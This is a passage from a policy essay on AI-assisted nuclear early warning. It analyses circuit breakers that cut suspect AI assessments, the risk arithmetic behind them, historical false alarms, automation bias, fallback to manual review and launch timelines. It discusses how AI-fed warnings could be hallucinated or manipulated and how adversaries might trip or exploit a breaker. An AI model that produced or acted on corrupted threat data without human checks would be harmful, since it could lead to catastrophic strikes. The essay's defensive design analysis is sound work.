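To check a system against the limit, engineers would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and follows what might happen next. Saltini and Pan start theirs with an AI system that hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may check the original readings from the early-warning system. If that fails too, the false data become the basis for strike recommendations. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives the risk from one kind of fault,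 and engineers would add up the risks from all kinds of faults. If the total exceeded the limit, the government would have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

For illustration, suppose that false threat data appear once in ten years, the automatic check misses 1 per cent of them, the operators miss 1 per cent of what remains, and leaders act on 10 per cent of the false warnings that reach them. The annual risk is

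0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million, which is ten times the proposed limit.

This assumes that the operators' mistakes are independent of the automatic check's failures. Suppose 10 per cent of the automatic check's failures have a cause that also defeats the operators, perhaps because both rely on the same AI summary. The operators' failure rate when the automatic check has failed then rises from 1 per cent to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01), or 10.9 per cent, and the annual risk becomes about eleven times as high. Making the operators ten times more reliable in other respects would reduce this risk by only about 7 per cent. Giving them sensor data that never passed through the AI could remove the shared cause and bring the risk back to 1 in a million.

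A circuit breaker would add another layer. If it caught 95 per cent of the false data and failed independently of everything else, the risk would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 20 million, which is within the limit. If the shared cause were still present in the other layers, the same breaker would leave the risk at more than five times the limit.

Saltini and Pan's limit covers only half of the always/never dilemma. A breaker that blocked every warning would meet it but leave the country unable to respond in time to a real attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, included both halves in an earlier model of American nuclear command. They compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability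 that the country could not respond, either because the command system malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They called their treatment of second-strike forces very crude, but their method is better suited to a breaker than a single limit is. A government could calculate both probabilities with and without the breaker to see how much ability to respond it would give up for each reduction in accidental launches.

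### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Critics can reasonably object that all of this puts precise numbers on things nobody has measured. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning shows how serious this problem is. They used a fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Their inputs included NORAD's conference counts and estimates of how often a crisis occurs. The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, but the 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold difference.

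Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how leaders would behave. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain that they had no historical case of a leader facing a convincing false alarm during a crisis between the two countries, so they treated every probability of launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

History provides only a weak check. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above 8 per cent. Confirming in the same way that the risk is below Saltini and Pan's limit would take about 30 million years without an accident. The low end of Barrett and colleagues' range is still 2,000 times that limit. Either their model greatly overstates the danger, or the older systems were already far too risky by this standard, even without modern AI.

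Martin Hellman, an engineer who has applied risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, points out that a reactor's cooling pump either works or fails, while crises vary continuously, and it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. He still thinks estimates within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think trying to quantify the risk would be worthwhile anyway, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

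*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. One answer to the objection is to do the same, then test whether a decision survives large changes in that belief. If the daily chance of attack in the sensor example were 100 times higher, at 1 in 10,000, a single alarm would still mean only a 9 per cent chance of a real attack, so even the country with vulnerable silos should not launch. The conclusion from two alarms is much less stable, because the probability of a real attack is 99 per cent if the daily chance is 1 in 10,000 but 1 per cent if it is 1 in 100 million. A rule against launching on one alarm therefore has a firm basis, while any exact threshold for two alarms rests largely on judgement.

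Comparisons between designs are also more reliable than absolute figures. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time. The researchers advise trusting ranges and overall trends more than specific values.

Engineers can also measure the failure rates of some individual layers. About 300 independent trials without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a check misses fewer than 1 per cent of false warnings. The Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring AI error rates on data like those the system would handle in use, and testing the system with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The military already makes a similar calculation for the "always" requirement. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*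 (Hayes 2026) reports that a 2020 Strategic Command instruction gives a figure for the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out. Trials of a breaker would need to send the same false warning through several layers at once, because testing each layer separately would not reveal a shared cause of failure.

### Thresholds in a crisis

An attack is more likely during a crisis, which seems to justify acting on less evidence. If the daily chance of attack rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the sensor in the earlier example means there is a 50 per cent chance of a real attack, about the same as two alarms in peacetime.

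NORAD once followed a similar logic. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that it "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the two, so a single faulty sensor might be enough to produce a high-confidence assessment of an attack.

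The calculation overstates the chance of attack if the crisis also makes false alarms more common. Forces move, enemies jam sensors, and officers are more likely to interpret ambiguous readings as signs of an attack. Borning expected officers to be less willing to attribute a warning to computer error in a crisis. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the single alarm would imply a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 50 per cent. Nobody knows the true false-alarm rate in a crisis, and Borning noted that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert.

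Manipulation is also more likely in a crisis, because an enemy or a third party has more to gain from it. If 1 warning in 100 were manipulated instead of 1 in 10,000, the detector from the first example would be right in 49 per cent of its trips instead of 1 per cent. This favours letting the breaker trip more readily. But a false trip would also do more harm in a crisis, since a real attack is more likely to be under way. For a country with a survivable force, the greater risk of manipulation should usually outweigh the greater harm from a false trip, but the choice is harder for a country that depends on vulnerable silos.

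According to Blair, NORAD once took the threat of sabotage and jamming seriously enough to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Under that rule, if a breaker disconnected a suspect data feed, the missing feed could count as evidence that missiles were coming. The breaker would have to notify every command post that it had caused the interruption, and the assessment rules would have to exclude that interruption as evidence of attack.

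Governments could reduce the temptation to improvise by writing the crisis settings in peacetime and requiring two independent kinds of sensor at every level of alert. They could also lower Lh by sending more submarines to sea early in a crisis. Leaders could then demand more proof when false warnings are hardest to dismiss, although a rival might mistake the departures for preparations to attack.

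## Fallback to manual operation and human review

When a circuit breaker trips, officers lose information they were relying on, possibly with only minutes left to decide. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what replaces the AI's assessment and how well people can work from it. No government has published a plan for this fallback, but in four false alarms between 1979 and 1995, officers had to decide whether the warnings from their systems were real.

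### What a trip should cause

The response could rise in five steps, so that weak evidence of a fault causes little disruption.

| Step | Response | Who starts it | Cost if the trip is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the AI assessment as suspect and name the failed check | The breaker | A few seconds of attention |
| 2 | Cut the AI's feed and show each sensor's own readings | The breaker | A slower, harder reading of the data |
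| 3 | Call an assessment by people who have not seen the AI's answer | The duty commander | Several minutes of skilled staff time |
| 4 | Contact the supposed attacker | A senior leader | The rival learns that the warning system may be impaired |
| 5 | Withhold the options that depend on the suspect data | Staff, under a rule the President approved earlier | Missiles in silos may be lost |

Engineers have to prepare for the second step when they lay out the network. If the raw readings reach a command post only through the AI's computer, cutting off the AI also cuts off the readings. The American network of 1980 had some of the direct links needed to prevent this. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the newest coastal radar sent data directly to all four main command posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD in Colorado, so an officer in Nebraska who doubted a radar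 report had to telephone to check it.

In the third step, the assessors should read the sensor data and call the radar sites before anyone tells them the AI's conclusion. Having the AI check its own output is a weaker test. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That may catch an outdated record, but a flaw in the software could affect both reviews.

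The fifth step withholds options that make sense only if the warning is true, chiefly launching silo missiles before they are hit. Moving leaders to safety and retaliating after confirmed nuclear explosions would remain available. A precedent appears in a Pentagon fact sheet from June 1980, described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was "under attack" before forces went beyond basic precautions. A president would probably insist on being able to restore a withheld option, and the rule could allow this if someone first explains which data failed and the President then gives a separate order.

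### Who may reset the breaker

Deciding that no attack is under way is separate from deciding that the AI is fit to use again. In June 1980, officers rejected a false attack warning within minutes, but finding the fault took much longer. On 6 June, three days after the first alarm, NORAD tried to reproduce the error by running its computers in the same configuration while they were still sending data to other command posts. The error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

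The best evidence for resetting a circuit breaker would be that engineers had found and fixed the cause, but they may never find it. NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure of November 1979. In July 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the suspect chip could not be made to fail again in tests. False events continued even after repairs, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, mid-1980s testimony by the GAO, Congress's auditor. A fault in a large AI model could be even harder to find than a bad chip.

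It would be safer to leave a tripped AI system out of use for the rest of the crisis while engineers examine a copy elsewhere. NORAD built an off-site test centre only after the 1979 alarm, because its earlier request for an isolated test computer had failed for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) expected the centre to prevent a repeat. If commanders need the AI back sooner, it should first handle known test signals correctly and agree with what people have concluded from two kinds of sensor. Its output should still be labelled suspect when it returns to use.

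Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. The same separation would suit a reset. One of its two approvers could come from the warning staff and the other from an engineering team outside the strike forces' chain of command. The system's developers should not decide alone, because they have a reputation to protect. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the 1983 alarm, later said that decorating him would have meant blaming the people who built the system.

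### Four false alarms

| Alarm | What appeared | What raised doubt | Independent evidence at hand | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | An all-out Soviet attack | The sensors themselves showed nothing | Raw satellite data and radar | Six or eight minutes |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | No logical pattern, and displays that disagreed | Data direct from the sensors | Minutes |
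| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Too few missiles, and a new, unreliable system | None before the decision | Minutes |
| January 1995 | One real rocket | A path leading away from Russia | Satellites watching American missile fields | Minutes, or about half an hour |

The 1979 alarm would probably have passed any check that looked for odd patterns. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the signature of a full attack and appeared at four command posts at once. The match between the four displays did not confirm an attack, because they were all showing the same simulated data. The National Security Archive says that test software was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display, and it calls the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion.

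To settle the matter, officers bypassed the computer, reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD concluded that there was no attack eight minutes after the first test data appeared, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that satellite data failed to confirm the attack after six minutes. By then at least ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had been ordered into the air or were preparing to take off. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which Wright thinks made officers sceptical from the start.

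The June 1980 alarm was easier to reject. At 2.26 a.m. Washington time, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Data received directly from the sensors also showed no launch, the missile counts did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

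The fallback itself then caused confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference automatically triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat. A breaker therefore needs its own message for "false alarm, stand down", so that officers do not have to send it through an escalation procedure. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

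Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Forden puts the start of that alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits the June 1980 alarm better.

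Petrov had much less evidence in 1983. Other satellites in the same system matched the first warning, bad weather prevented a visual check, and radar could not yet have seen a missile. The console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he thought the system was not technically capable of that much certainty. He also doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, estimates that he had eight to 15 minutes for checks and reports that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, and ground radar showed nothing unusual minutes later, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*.

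Some of this was luck, since Petrov was covering for a sick colleague and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. His best argument, that nobody attacks with five missiles, would fail against an enemy who used a few missiles to destroy a capital or blind the radars. A manual fallback in 1983 would have left officers to decide using one kind of sensor and a hunch. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding satellites that watched the missile fields from a second angle, which helped later officers more than an order to use good judgement could have.

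In 1995, Russian warning equipment correctly detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. On radar, it resembled a Trident missile fired from a submarine. Accounts differ on what followed. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10. A former Russian diplomat wrote that the alarm did reach the briefcase but that officials resolved it in minutes.

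A breaker that looks for corrupted data would not have tripped in this case. Norway had notified Russia by letter on 21 December 1994, giving the launch site and the areas where parts would fall, but this evidence apparently never reached the radar crew. Tracking can also resolve such cases without a letter. In March 1980, Soviet submarine missiles appeared to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes because the impact point turned out to be in Kamchatka.

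### Would merged feeds have hidden the clue?

In June 1980, the clue that the attack warning was false was a contradiction between two displays. Software that fused the displays into one picture could have hidden this contradiction from officers. If it had given NORAD's processed feed more weight than the direct readings, officers would have seen an attack reported with somewhat lower confidence. A single shared picture would also have removed the disagreement between command posts. The software might instead have flagged the mismatch immediately, but only if its designers had made it report conflicts as well as resolve them.

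Whether software would have caught the 1979 false alarm depends on where the test data entered the system. Software that compared the display with live sensor data would have had an excellent chance of rejecting the attack as false. But if the simulated readings had reached the software as if they came from the sensors, it would have confirmed the attack, and officers would have needed a separate line to the radars to discover the error.

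Merging different kinds of evidence would probably have helped in 1995, because the combined picture would have shown one rocket and no launches from American missile fields. In 1983 there was no second kind of evidence to merge. A model given the sun's position might have recognised the reflection, but one trained without such cases might have reported five missiles with high confidence. An officer would then need to know, as Petrov did, when the system's confidence was unjustified. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network.

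Designers face this choice now. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Keeping each sensor's display running beside the merged one would preserve the kind of clue available in 1980, if someone is assigned to watch the separate displays.

### How people treat a machine's advice

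Human review can fail through automation bias, but also through algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

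A 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found a large automation bias among students monitoring instruments in a simulated flight. The students responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events without an automated aid, but to only 59 per cent with an aid that failed to announce them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that accurate instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

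*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave warning officers with the level of knowledge at which people are most likely to over-rely on AI. Answers also depended on how competent the aid was described as being, which gives some support to putting a "suspect" label on the screen.

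Kahn and Horowitz later ran the same experiment with Samotin at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, which suggests that training may help. But the cadets were volunteers from 529 invited, the median time for a complete survey was 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI lessons from the effects of military training or West Point's admissions process.

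Wargames offer more realistic decisions, but so far they have not tested whether AI advice changes people's minds. In *Human vs. Machine*, experts acted as National Security Council members advising the President over two moves, in a crisis designed to have no best answer. The language models played separately and did not advise the experts.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If warning software had been right for three years, its operators would have strong reason to stop checking it, and they might then miss the error that the breaker exists to catch.

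One remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Both aircraft studies asked for an answer first, but only to measure how many people switched, and neither had a group that saw the advice first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the remedy more directly in 2021, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced people to think, including one that required their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that worked best. Officers might dislike them too, and a deadline would give them a good excuse to skip the step. Denying the third-step assessors access to the AI's screen would remove that temptation.

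### Keeping the skills

People lose skills when a machine does the work for them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline. A breaker trip would more closely resemble what happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

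Manual fallback depends on the number of staff as much as on their skill. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used Maven and about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If a circuit breaker shut off such software, those 20 people could not do the work of 2,000. A headquarters that uses AI to cut staff therefore loses people it would need for manual operation. Missile warning needs fewer people, but each shift would still need enough to read the infrared and radar data separately, telephone the sensor sites and brief a commander without help from the AI.

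Drills should include AI errors that trigger no fault warning, because operators notice an empty screen more easily than a believable mistake. Some should mix false tracks with a simulated real attack, the case Hart and Goldwater worried about. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario and whether training gave controllers enough practice in judgement. Assigning warning officers to help debug the software, as Petrov had done, would teach them how it fails. Exercise organisers would have to keep the drills off the live network, or they could cause a false alarm like the one in November 1979.

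### Calling the other side

If sensor data cannot show whether an attack is real, a leader can ask the supposed attacker. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for written messages in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A 1971 agreement requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, in circumstances that could risk nuclear war. A breaker trip might require such a notification. A 1976 agreement between them, published by the National Security Archive, covers NUCFLASH messages, the American term for reports of nuclear incidents that could lead to war.

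Governments have been slow to use such channels. According to Chatham House, nobody used the hotline during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders. After the 1979 false alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a worried message on 14 November, and American officials argued over the wording of a reply until 4 December. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open risk reduction centres, which exchange notices of missile launches, but Russia and Norway have no equivalent link.

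Even an immediate reply may not be believed. An attacker would deny attacking, and Forden argues that Russia would never expect the United States to pass on warnings of its own strike. He made this point about a planned joint warning centre in Moscow, but it also applies to a telephone call.

The message could also be a forgery. In November 2008, during the Mumbai attacks, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister reportedly telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. Voice cloning would make such a hoax easier now. Digitally signed text is harder to fake than a voice, and confirming the message over a second channel would help if an enemy had broken into the first. The most dangerous forgery might be a reassuring message meant to make the victim ignore a true warning.

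The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a more resilient hotline called CATALINK, which would connect several nuclear-armed states through simple devices and a network meant to keep working when ordinary communications fail. Its open design would let each government inspect the equipment. CATALINK could get an authentic message through a damaged network, but the sender might still be lying, so a message alone should never reset the breaker. A message is most useful when it contains something the recipient's own sensors can check, such as a research rocket's launch site and expected landing point.

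## Time delays and the pressure to launch quickly

A government that plans to launch under attack may not have the minutes needed to check a suspect warning by hand. The time available depends on where the missiles come from, and the harm from using all of it depends on how many of the country's own weapons would survive the attack.

### From liftoff to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unusually detailed public timetable of a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that the first missiles would hit 27 to 30 minutes after liftoff. The third column of the table shows the minutes left after each step if the flight takes 30 minutes. The fourth column shows the minutes left if the steps take the same time but the flight takes only 15 minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on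 Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives that flight time for missiles launched from submarines near the American coast.

| Step | Minutes after liftoff | Left of 30 minutes | Left of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 29 | 14 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 26 | 11 |
| Staff reach the President and connect advisers | 4–9 | 21 | 6 |
| Strategic Command briefs the President | 9–10 | 20 | 5 |
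| Radars confirm the attack | 10–15 | 15 | 0 |
| The President deliberates | 10–17 | 13 | None |
| The President gives the order and proves identity | 17–17.5 | 12.5 | None |
| The Pentagon sends the order | 18–20 | 10 | None |
| Crews authenticate it and prepare the missiles | 20–22 | 8 | None |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 3 | None |

The President has about seven minutes to deliberate and is briefed on the options before the radars have confirmed anything. Other estimates are lower. In BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), Blair himself estimated six minutes at most, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds. An interactive timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two or three minutes at most. These estimates are outsiders' reconstructions, and they differ by almost as much as the delay that a breaker might add.

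An attack from a nearby submarine leaves no time for this procedure. In Blair's timetable, the first launch comes five minutes after the President's decision, so the President would have to decide by minute 10, just as the briefing ends, for any missile to leave before impact. For the whole salvo to leave in time, the President would have to decide by minute 5, when staff might still be trying to reach him or her. Staff would presumably hurry, but the President would still have little time to think.

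The first warheads might also hit Washington before others reached the silos, which are far inland, killing the person entitled to launch the missiles while they were still intact. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied this problem at Congress's request. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), called an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair added that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning to act on.

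### What a pause would rule out

Suppose a breaker trips at minute 4 and the warning teams need five more minutes to assess the sensor data by hand. If every later step happens five minutes late, the American missiles launch between minutes 27 and 32, as Russian warheads begin to land. The President could still launch them all on the original schedule by deliberating for two minutes instead of seven.

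The same five minutes would not have to delay the decision if they began at minute 10. Officers would check the suspect assessment while radar data arrived and the President talked to advisers, and they would finish by minute 15, two minutes before the decision. Designers should therefore run the breaker's checks alongside the other steps wherever they can.

A 30-minute delay would eliminate launch under attack as a response to any missile attack, but it would affect submarines much less. According to Blair, submarines would normally start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed. With the delay, they would start firing a little over an hour after the attack began. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has calculated that everything before the launch procedure must fit into 18 to 28 minutes, because submarines need 12 minutes to launch and silos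 need two. The 18-minute limit applies only if submarines have to fire before impact, which is unnecessary if they are hidden.

What a delay rules out also depends on the kind of nuclear use it applies to.

| Delay | First use | Retaliation before impact | Retaliation after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A strike on a missile about to launch | Some or all of the silo launch, unless the delay overlaps with other steps | Almost nothing |
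| 30 minutes | Most strikes on targets about to move or fire | All of it | Little, if submarines and a lawful commander survive |
| 24 hours | Any use on the day a crisis breaks out | All of it | A same-day reply, including a limited one meant to prevent further strikes |

Chambers and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a president might want to act fast. The most likely is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon and Washington wants to deter further use. The pressure would then build over hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline. A president might also want to destroy an enemy's weapons before they were used, which could leave minutes or hours. The third situation is saving American missiles from an incoming attack. It is the only one that always leaves just minutes, and they judge it the least likely.

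A breaker could have a separate rule for each case. First use should have the longest hold, because it would probably be a response to intelligence that an enemy is about to fire, and AI could have helped produce that intelligence. Before impact, the hold could last until people had read the infrared and radar data separately. The hold should end once sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on the country's territory, because people would then know the attack was real. The United States already has a system to detect such explosions. Officials would still need to work out who was responsible, especially after a single explosion.

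### Which forces can wait

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. Of these, 400 are on missiles in silos, roughly 970 are on submarine missiles, 300 are at bomber bases and 100 are bombs in Europe. Only the 400 in silos, a little under a quarter, depend on launch under attack. Bombers can escape by taking off if warned early enough, but crews do not normally keep them loaded with nuclear weapons.

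The 970 submarine warheads would not all survive a surprise attack, because many of the boats would be in port. The reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* says that four or five of the 14 are typically on patrol. If the warheads were spread evenly over the fleet, those boats would carry about 280 to 350 of them. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since submarines in long overhauls carry none. A president who waited would still have hundreds of warheads that an enemy could not find, and more if other boats had gone to sea early in the crisis.

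Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles. Some are mobile, but Chambers and colleagues note that Russia and China keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port in peacetime. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes how Soviet mobile launchers were thought to respond to a warning, scattering to prepared positions before getting ready to fire. A breaker should still allow launchers to scatter, since the move is reversible and makes it easier to wait, although a rival might misread it.

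China's nuclear forces have had a long delay built in. SIPRI estimates that China stores the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers, with perhaps up to 34 deployed. A breaker that delayed a Chinese launch decision by half an hour would make little difference if crews first had to fetch and fit the warheads. But SIPRI also reports a Pentagon assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China is also developing an early-warning system. If those missiles carried warheads every day, China would face some of the same time pressure as the United States and Russia.

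Britain carries its whole arsenal on four submarines and normally keeps one at sea. It gains nothing by launching quickly while that submarine stays hidden, but if an enemy found it, Britain could suddenly lose its ability to retaliate. SIPRI reports that British patrols have lengthened from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to 150 to 200 days in recent years, which puts growing strain on the one submarine that allows Britain to wait before launching.

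Delay is hardest to accept for a country with a small land-based nuclear force and a stronger enemy. Chambers and colleagues describe a war in which the United States might try to destroy North Korea's launchers before they left their garrisons. North Korean leaders who expected this would have reason to fire or disperse at the first warning, and they might lose most of their arsenal during a 30-minute pause. Pakistan and India share a border, so a missile could arrive before a conference like the American one had finished. India now has three missile submarines, according to SIPRI, but the first is thought to carry a missile with only a short range. Such countries would have to hide or protect their weapons before adopting a breaker with a long delay.

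### The case for giving up prompt launch

Two reforms would build delay into the system permanently. One is to end launch under attack by changing plans and orders. Crews would stay ready, but the military would no longer prepare to fire before the first warheads land. The other is de-alerting, which alters the weapons themselves, for example by taking warheads off missiles, so that nobody can launch them for hours or days.

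The Canadian Pugwash Group argues for the first reform on the grounds that a false warning cannot start a war if a country never retaliates before a nuclear explosion, because no explosion follows a false warning. The reform would delay retaliation by a few minutes. It would work against every fault in the warning system, including ones that a breaker's detector would miss. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports a related argument from critics of the present timetable, who say that a president who could not launch quickly would necessarily have time to wait for better information.

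Blair thought the danger came partly from habit. In *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), he recalls waiting in a launch bunker during the alert of October 1973, after hundreds of hours in simulators had conditioned crews to expect a launch order. Rehearsing quick launches may make them seem the natural response. Blair wanted the United States to give up first use and launch on warning, and to build a command network that could survive an attack and direct retaliation later.

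Global Zero, the disarmament group that Blair co-founded, proposed going further. According to the group, its 2015 commission, led by the retired general James Cartwright, called for Washington and Moscow to drop launch on warning immediately and stand down their high-alert forces in phases. Global Zero's 2018 alternative to the Trump administration's nuclear policy would have taken the silo missiles off alert and phased them out over ten years. According to a Global Zero summary, it would also have increased the time needed to ready submarines from minutes to between 24 and 72 hours.

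The submarine proposal would put more strain on the command network than on the submarines. A submarine can stay hidden during three days of launch preparations, so its warheads would survive. But a president or successor would have to stay alive and in contact with the submarine for those three days, while an enemy tried to destroy every transmitter. Without the kind of network Blair wanted, a long delay could prevent a launch altogether.

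### Objections and replies

Opponents of these reforms object first that the land-based missiles could be lost. Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch quickly helps to deter Russia, because Russian planners cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos, and because a president with only minutes to decide might respond on a scale they had not expected. The study recommends keeping the option to launch quickly, even though successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it.

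The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* makes a related case for silo-based missiles. Destroying a hardened silo takes multiple strikes by powerful warheads, so an attacker would have to use a large part of its arsenal on the silos. That is a reason to have silos, but it gives little support to launching from them early, because the attacker would need just as many warheads if the United States planned to wait. Two warheads for each of the 450 silos would come to 900, and the American submarines would still be at sea.

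Prompt launch therefore adds uncertainty for an attacker to a deterrent that already rests mainly on submarines. That uncertainty probably has some value, because an attacker who knew the missiles would not be launched promptly could plan with more confidence. The United States could keep part of that value by retaining the technical ability to launch promptly while telling its staff not to plan on it. Chambers and colleagues see a risk that adversaries would learn of such a change if it were made in secret. If they did, the United States would lose the benefit of the uncertainty, but its submarines would be as hard to find as before.

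A second objection is that a known pause encourages an adversary to attack during it. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review, which Chambers and colleagues quote, concluded that de-alerting silo missiles would give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". An adversary might have the same incentive when a circuit breaker trips, or might trip the breaker deliberately before attacking.

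The enemy's gain would depend on what the pause exposed. If it exposed 400 warheads while several hundred others remained hidden at sea, an attack would still bring ruinous retaliation. Eurasia Review's *US Asked To Abandon Cold War Nuke Strategy* quotes Global Zero's stronger claim that de-alerting on both sides would make forces more survivable, since each side would have more warning of an attack. That holds only if each side can see the other preparing, so de-alerting would not help against a country that secretly kept some weapons ready.

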